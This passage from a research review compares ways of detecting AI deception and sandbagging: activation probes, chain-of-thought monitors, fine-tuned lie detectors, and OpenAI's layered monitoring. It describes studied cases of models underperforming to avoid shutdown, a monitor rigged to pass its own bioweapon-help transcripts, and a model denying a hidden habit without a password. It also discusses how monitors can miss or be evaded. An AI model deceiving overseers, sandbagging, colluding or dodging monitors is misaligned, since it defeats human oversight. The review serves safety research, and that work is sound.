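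A developer may not need a detector for sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some benign models, so it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. There is no equally simple remedy for the agent that plants a fault, because the developer would have to know what a faultless repair looks like.

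### Tasks where reading the reasoning isn't enough

Another approach is to look for questions about a model that its reasoning doesn't answer, instead of studying concealment. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks around such questions. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effect of an intervention on it, or identifying a property of its distribution of answers.

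In one task, a detector sees part of a chain of thought by the open model Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This can be hard to predict. In one example, Qwen checked a maths answer 13 times without changing it. To avoid basing a label on a single continuation, the researchers resampled 50 continuations from the same point and kept the case only if at least 45 agreed. They also balanced positive and negative cases within each length range.

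They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning with or without labelled examples. They also included a classifier that uses only word frequencies. Their main score for yes-or-no tasks is

(share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases correctly passed).

Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a detector that always answers yes scores zero. The researchers also tested each method on cases that differed from its training cases.

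*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that tuned monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance on its nine tasks. Probes and word frequencies outperformed the language model monitors on six of them. Every probe predicted when Qwen would stop with an AUC above 0.90, even after training on different kinds of problems. GPT-5.2 scored below chance on the main measure.

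These results show that a reader of the reasoning can miss useful information, but they don't show that all of it came from activations. The word-frequency classifier, which used only the text, was among the methods that scored significantly above chance. Like the probes, it was trained on many labelled cases from the task, an advantage the prompted monitors lacked.

Some of the monitors' failure also comes from where they set the threshold for answering yes. When they had to predict whether Qwen would stop, the monitors that gave confidence scores answered yes for 93% of the cases from unfamiliar data, although only half of those cases were positive. A detector that answers yes this often can score at most 0.14 on the main measure, however well it ranks the cases. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one model with a few prompts and that another monitor might do better.

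No method performed best on every task. Language model monitors did about as well as other methods, or better, on several tasks. Most methods stayed close to chance at identifying unusual answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's internal state may contain no learnable signal for that task.

These tasks help the carry-over argument because nobody trained the models to hide anything, so they test ordinary reasoning that happens to be uninformative. But a model that doesn't announce when it will stop thinking isn't misbehaving. One task that is a little more relevant to safety tests whether Gemma 3 27B, after a user has repeatedly told it that its answers are wrong, will use a command that supposedly deletes it. Probes and word frequencies did much better than monitors on that task too. Success on these tasks shows that a probe can predict the behaviour of a model that isn't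 trying to mislead anyone.

### Lies from models that nobody trained to lie

Detectors may fail to generalise because researchers test them on artificial examples of deception. If a model was trained to lie, or if someone else wrote the lies, a detector might learn to recognise that procedure instead of dishonesty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They elicited lies from open models in 12 settings, without training the models to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples.

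In a typical setting, the researchers asked a question neutrally to record what the model appeared to believe, then asked it again under pressure. In one chess problem, the model learned that its recent rating was close to a limit and that exceeding it would mean permanent shutdown. The model then chose a worse move than it had under a neutral prompt, and stood by that move when questioned.

The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types that appeared in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without extra training.

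Whether a detector transferred depended on surface similarity between the kinds of deception. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model again pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. A detector trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

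The finding weakens the argument that models trained to deceive are a uniquely poor test, since detectors failed in the same way on models that lied without such training. But it doesn't show that the trained models are a good test. The settings put heavy pressure on the models, some included explicit instructions to lie, and the researchers didn't test reward hacking or deception during real use.

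The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 changed about 25% of them when it reviewed them with full information about each case. Consistent labeling errors could contribute to the drop on new types. If the labels for flattery often mark agreement as lying, a detector can score well by learning to detect agreement, which won't help it detect sandbagging. Random errors alone don't explain the drop, because the same labels allowed an AUC of 0.95 on familiar types.

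Hopkins and colleagues did not use probes. Their detectors were fine-tuned language models that answered a question about a transcript. The researchers say that methods based on internal representations might do better, though with generalisation problems of their own. A capable reader could also detect most of the lies. The much larger Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. The study is therefore best read as a warning about how detectors are tested. A probe's AUC could be 0.95 on deleted tests and fall just as far on a planted fault, and testing it on more deleted tests would not reveal the drop.

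### Would a strategic deceiver be easier to catch?

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) makes the most developed argument that probes will carry over. It was written by the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a research organisation that also took part in the auditing game. The team accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But strategic deception requires more, such as lying only when the model won't be caught or inventing justifications that fit what the reader already knows. The team argues that doing this consistently probably requires a strong internal representation both of the truth and of the fact that the model is being deceptive, which a probe could find.

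If models trained against a monitor mostly act out of habit, they should give an intent probe less to detect than an agent that plants a fault on purpose does. Results on these models may therefore underestimate how well the probe would detect such an agent.

The team also expects hiding from a probe to be harder than hiding from a text monitor during ordinary reinforcement learning. Training usually rewards outputs and puts little direct pressure on internal features. Suppressing these features also tends to make the model less capable, because it uses them, and models have difficulty learning entirely new ones late in training. This supports the premise about pressure on activations, as long as the developer keeps the probe out of the reward. When Wong and colleagues put a probe in the reward, activations sometimes moved away from it.

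Text monitors have weaknesses that a probe doesn't share. The team built a monitor that judged transcripts accurately, except that it always declared a transcript safe if it recognised it as one of its own in which it had helped with biological weapons. The transcripts did not state which model had written them. A linear probe has no aims, so it can't collude in this way. The team also built a model that always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denied doing so unless it received a password. A text monitor that questions such a model may find no evidence of the hidden goal in its answers.

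The sceptics can accept that strategic deception leaves traces and still reject the inference. Even if the deceptive agent has a representation of its deception, a probe trained on deleted tests may not respond to it. If the trained models act by reflex, as Smith and colleagues suspect, a probe can't learn to recognise deceptive intent from their hacks, and a good score on those hacks can't confirm that it has. FAR.AI's own example has the same problem. The team says that the "incidentally" model knows its hidden goal, since it reveals the goal when given the password, but its denial could be a trained response to a question without the password.

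Angelou and Smith question whether intent corresponds to any single quantity in the model, and their doubt also applies here. The FAR.AI team acknowledges that a linear probe can extract only features that the model represents linearly, that researchers can pick out the wrong feature, and that probes may generalise less easily than language model monitors, which start with broad knowledge of the world. The team calls for much larger and more varied datasets to test how well probes generalise.

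Both sides accept that reflexive and strategic concealment may look different inside a model. They disagree about whether the difference helps a probe trained on one and used on the other. The evidence so far favours the sceptics, because AISI's probes got worse as the models and tasks changed and the lie detectors failed on new types of lie. But on the harder task AISI's probes still ranked sandbagging far better than the text monitor did, and nobody has tested these probes on a confirmed strategic deceiver.

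### Probes in use before the question is settled

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own models, with activation probes as the first layer and a language model reviewer as the second. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from the company's coding agent go straight to the reviewer.

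According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the meantime, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

This is a sensible but limited way to find out what the probes miss. If they miss 100 episodes of misbehaviour, the chance that none reaches the reviewer is under 1%, but if they miss only 10, it is about 60%. The reviewer also sees only the conversation, the chain of thought and the tool use, so misbehaviour that the probes miss and that doesn't show in that text would stay uncounted, however large the sample.

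Outside researchers may soon have models better suited to this question. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, and will assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. Another, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals.

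### The testbeds side by side

No existing testbed combines reliable labels, misbehaviour that text doesn't reveal, and a model that conceals for its own ends. The testbeds have different weaknesses, so a detector that works on several would have stronger support than one that works on a single testbed.

| Testbed | Source of the concealment | Quality of the labels | Visibility in text | Realism |
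|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained against a reasoning monitor | Reward for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag | High if a program checks what the model did | Low in the reasoning, often high in the actions | Real reward hacking, but in small models, on narrow tasks, and with a penalty that developers try to avoid |
| Prompted sandbagging (Bloom and Cooney) | An instruction to underperform | Fairly high, since the model succeeds without the instruction, but few cases on the hard task | Obvious from the instruction, much less so without it | Low, because the model is following orders |
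| Password-locked sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | Training to imitate a weaker model | High, since the password restores performance | Very low | Good for a malicious developer, doubtful for a model that plans its own deception |
| Nine chain-of-thought tasks (Ivanova and colleagues) | Usually none; the reasoning just leaves the answer out | High where researchers resampled many times | Low for the monitors and people tested, though word frequencies often help | Mostly ordinary behaviour of untampered models, and little of it is misbehaviour |
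| Elicited lies (Hopkins and colleagues) | Pressure or instructions in the prompt | Moderate; about 25% changed on review | High for a very large model, lower for small ones | No training to lie, but contrived situations |
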